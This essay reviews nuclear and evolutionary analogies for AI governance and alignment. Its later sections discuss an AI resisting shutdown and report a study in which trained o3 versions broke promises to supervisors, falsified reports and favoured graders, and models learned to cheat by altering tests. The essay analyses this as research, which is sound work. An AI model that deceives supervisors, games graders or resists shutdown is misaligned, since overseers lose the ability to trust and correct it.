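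Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, takes the opposite view, that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than the Industrial Revolution. His reasons include the systemic risks and the need for coordination. The comparison with industrialisation is also an analogy and needs the same checking. It seems a good guide to how widely AI will be used, and so to the drawbacks of giving the state control over it. It offers less reassurance that bans on harmful uses will work, because such bans work best when the authorities can catch offenders or deter them before they do irreversible damage.

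Klyman and Piliero put the objection about generality another way, arguing that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, but an AI system that helps a chemist find a new drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes this picture of the nuclear past, although she was not replying to Horowitz and Kahn. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where the line was. Governments and experts settled the thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the rules that states would accept, even when stricter ones were available. The future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as AI's does now, and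 several thought they could not stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

So the lack of an agreed line for AI today is only weak evidence that nobody could draw one. But nuclear negotiators could argue over physical quantities, such as how far a country had enriched its uranium. It is not clear what AI negotiators could use instead, since a single model can have both peaceful and harmful uses. Röhrlich's history weakens the argument about hard lines, but it doesn't answer the objections about generality or copying.

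### An International Atomic Energy Agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the agency as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also used it as an example.

Most of the researchers in Hatz's review who discuss the model stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and changes faster than an institution can respond, and private companies lead its development. Critics also say that the bombing of Hiroshima led to agreement on the risks of nuclear weapons, while there is no such agreement on the risks of AI. Röhrlich's work suggests that they exaggerate this difference, because the shock of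 1945 did not simply convince world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They took more than a decade to create the agency, and Eisenhower, who proposed it in 1953, also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order.

Horowitz and Kahn make a more fundamental criticism, describing the system around the IAEA as essentially an export cartel, in which suppliers give nuclear materials to countries that want energy and withhold them from those that want weapons. On this account, inspectors have leverage because the system they belong to controls something countries cannot get elsewhere. Without a comparable input, an AI agency could publish standards and run tests, but it would have less to offer a government that turned it away.

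By mid-2026 laboratory leaders were asking for something closer to a national regulator. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan within five weeks. All three wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Amodei used the US Federal Aviation Administration as his example and wanted the government to be able to block a release.

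A national regulator avoids some of the IAEA's difficulties because it has legal power over companies in its own country and can inspect them without permission. It has no such power abroad, which is the problem the nuclear comparison was supposed to help with. At the Security Council in September, Amodei called on world leaders to set common standards for testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure" that would constrain AI.

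### The Baruch Plan and its several lessons

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, countries would have handed control of nuclear technology to an international organisation, which would have controlled the raw materials and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The Soviet Union rejected it.

Researchers in Hatz's review draw different lessons from this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe are struck by how far the plan got. They argue that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. This suggests that it helps to have ambitious plans ready and to act while a crisis is fresh.

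Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise the Soviet view that the plan would have made American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the later Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean and why restraint would benefit them. Emery-Xu and colleagues, meanwhile, want to revive the idea of international control.

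The first two lessons conflict, since one favours acting early and the other suggests that an early agreement will fail. To choose between them, we would need to know why the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe list several causes, including Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Fairer terms might have saved the plan if the terms were the problem, but not if distrust would have defeated any plan. Carroll and Sørensen's test is hard to apply here because it requires an account of what caused the outcome, which is difficult to establish from a single case.

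Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation fits some of what happened in 2026. Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. At the Security Council, Fu warned against forming cliques in technology and against major powers seeking "digital hegemony". That sounds much like the Soviet objection, although a public speech may not reveal what China would accept in private. The failure of the Baruch Plan serves more as a warning about Amodei's further hope that the whole world would eventually join, because rivals would then have to accept rules written by the countries that had kept chips from them. It is not an argument against starting the coalition, which could begin without China's consent.

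## Does evolution show what goals trained AI systems will have?

While the nuclear analogy is mostly about what governments might do with AI, the analogy with biological evolution is about whether AI systems will end up with the goals their developers tried to give them. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect that superhuman AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

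### The argument step by step

1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread. *Inclusive genetic fitness* measures how well an individual's genes spread to later generations, through relatives as well as through children.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship. These once went along with spreading one's genes, but people who understand the connection still use contraception.
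3. Developers also select AI systems by results. In *gradient descent*, a computer repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a model, each time in the direction that would have improved its score.
4. A trained system may therefore pursue something other than what its developers trained it for, and the difference may appear only when it has options that it lacked in training.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain how selecting for one result can produce an urge for something else. A squirrel would need a brain that understood winter, food and breeding to hide nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring. Squirrels had to survive winters without such a brain, so selection favoured those with a simple urge to hide nuts. Similarly, a taste for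 sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food until people invented junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also reinforces whatever improves the score most easily. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, even when a user is losing touch with reality.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. That is true, but the argument requires only a standard that determines which designs survive, such as fitness or a training score.

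In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope points out a more serious disanalogy. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they do not want. AI systems also encounter human values throughout training, while early humans never encountered the idea of genetic fitness and so could hardly have adopted it as a goal. Yudkowsky himself noted in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago.

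Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training data are ambiguous. A model that tries to help people and one that tries to make people say it has helped can get the same scores, and developers cannot penalise only one of them until they find a case where the two behave differently. A model may also understand what people value without valuing it, as biologists understand genetic fitness without trying to maximise their own. Pope's disanalogy should still make a divergence less likely than it was in evolution, but how much less depends on how often developers can tell the two kinds of model apart.

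### Evolution or a lifetime of learning?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks evolution is the wrong analogy for training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares training to the learning a person does in one lifetime.

| In AI development | If the source is evolution | If the source is a lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Genetic fitness | Innate drives, such as hunger and pain |
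| Training | Natural selection over many generations | Learning from birth onwards |
| Trained system | Human beings | How an adult thinks and acts |

Evolution had to use blind search to find the brain's way of learning. Engineers write an AI system's learning program themselves, so Byrnes compares them to evolution and their code to the genome. He expects engineers to keep writing these programs themselves, because the programs rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out, and running them takes too much computing power for a computer to try millions of them.

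Pope uses the same distinction in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Modern people learned their tastes by growing up with modern food, not by living on the savannah. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern humans are different training runs, so comparing them does not show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

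The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, does not find this reassuring. If Pope is right, a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems. Pope's point also fits some examples better than others. Many of the women who first took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, so their desires had largely formed before it became an option.

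Byrnes does not think changing the source removes the problem either. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he imagines a designer, Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, and tests them in the Africa of the time. When she returns today, she finds people taking hormonal birth control, using drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring video games instead of the land around them. Although Ev chose every drive herself, she could not foresee what people would do with options they invented later.

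Unlike Ev, who left her humans alone for 100,000 years, developers can test a system before releasing it and supervise it afterwards. Byrnes accepts that this is important but remains mostly pessimistic, because a system that keeps learning may come up with ideas and options that no earlier test covered. In 2021 he wrote that he had no idea whether safe AI would be easier to build if its development resembled evolution or if engineers designed the learning program.

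*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a source between the two. A breeder, like a developer, looks at the results and chooses what to favour. But a breeder who selects friendly dogs sees only their behaviour and may not know what causes it.

### Did humans fail by evolution's standard?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans are one of evolution's great successes. On a measure of gene copies where a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. He also argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of extinct intelligent species. He thinks it doesn't matter that few people consciously try to spread their genes, because those genes have spread anyway.

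Commenters on the essay replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not large populations as such. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than others, but each copy of it makes the whole species breed slightly less. The gene will spread even if the species then dies out. Also, people with the most freedom to choose how many children to have often choose to have few. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

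In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace takes the still broader view that natural selection favours whatever continues to exist. By that standard humanity may be doing very well, since it has some chance of spreading to other galaxies. One commenter replied that survival is useful for almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that humans want it.

That reply makes human success a poor guide to AI, even if Cannell and Grace are right about humans. People could become numerous without caring about their genes because staying alive and gaining control of resources helped them get other things they wanted. Developers want AI systems to be honest and to accept being switched off, and a system with different goals might have no such reason to do either. The original argument can also hold even if humans have succeeded, because it requires only that they want things other than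 genetic fitness, which Cannell mostly accepts.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares also expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend far beyond what it was trained on, while its *alignment* (the fit between its aims and its developers' intentions) will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". A system could have the wrong goals without such a jump, so this claim needs separate support.

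Soares argues that a system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from very different tasks, and that those lessons work almost everywhere, but that nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers prefer. Suppose developers train a system to let certain characters remove it from a video game. The training may work well in games, but a more capable system could realise that being switched off would stop it from achieving anything else, and begin to resist it. Soares's evidence from evolution is that humans quickly outdid other animals, for instance by building machines that fly faster and higher than any bird, but did not start eating for the sake of genetic fitness when they learned what it was.

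Pope explains the human jump differently. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update. Human culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have moved about 100,000 times faster than evolution. The jump came from using learning that had previously been lost. AI developers have no similar source of unused learning, because they do not give each model billions of learning steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the next.

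Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast if AI systems start doing AI research or collecting their own training data. But he expects smaller jumps than human culture produced, and thinks researchers can already use existing systems to test whether either process is dangerous.

Mowshowitz replies that these two processes are much like culture, since in both cases learners improve the training of their successors. Many copies of an AI researcher working at machine speed could accelerate progress enormously. Byrnes adds that human knowledge grows because people not only pass on ideas but also judge which ones make sense, discard the rest and build on what remains. He thought the public models of January 2025 did little of this, and that a large change would come when AI could do all of it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement may no longer hold.

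Pope's account of culture weakens the evolutionary evidence for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because it attributes the human jump to a cause that AI training lacks. The replies give other reasons to expect rapid progress, but these come from facts about AI and don't depend on the analogy to evolution. They also leave open whether alignment would fail during such a jump. Soares's case that it would fail relies mainly on his argument about what training teaches.

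### What a single case can establish

Pope concludes that evolution is no evidence about AI. Mowshowitz thinks this cannot be right. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would have had some reason to worry less about AI, so what actually happened must be some reason to worry more. The logic is sound, but how much more depends on how similar the causes are in the two cases, and Pope and Byrnes have found large differences.

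*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists other parallels between evolution and machine learning, such as arms races in which attackers usually beat defenders. These parallels suggest some structural similarity, but they don't show how often trained systems acquire unintended goals, and human evolution is only one case.

Even if the objections hold, the analogy shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. It does not show how likely this is with AI, or how harmful it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence would probably not steer towards anything good, and that claim needs much more support than a possibility.

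Researchers have seen such a divergence in AI systems, so they no longer need evolution to show that it can happen. One game-playing program learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward, and a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite both examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), then ask whether the same thing happens in a much more capable system.

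### Testing what a trained model pursues

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries answers and an automatic grader scores them. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to get a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to create situations where the two goals conflicted.

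Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy used the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was *reward-seeking*. The researchers used training rather than stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

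Researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but in three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Preferences among the other three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but weaker and less certain on some longer ones.

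Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke it.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

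In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leaders. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Before it read any documents, that version had broken the promise at a rate close to the 87%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The method also identified models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. In one comparison of coding style, this training raised the gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

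Højmark and colleagues had only one full training run to study, and most of their tasks were short. The invented documents may have changed the models in other ways, although flaws in the documents would not easily explain why later versions responded differently from earlier ones. The method also cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Because the o3 versions had no safety training, the percentages do not show how often the o3 that OpenAI released would break a promise.

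The results support the evolution argument's conclusion better than its analogy. Humans ended up largely indifferent to fitness, the standard by which evolution selected them. The later versions of o3 paid more attention to the standard by which training selected them, and the danger was that this standard might differ from what the developers wanted. Evolution has no counterpart to that danger, because nobody was using fitness to measure something else. The program that ignored the coin is closer to the human case.

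The difference affects what developers should do. A more accurate grader would make a reward-seeking model behave better when it expected to be graded, but would help little once the model concluded that nobody was checking.
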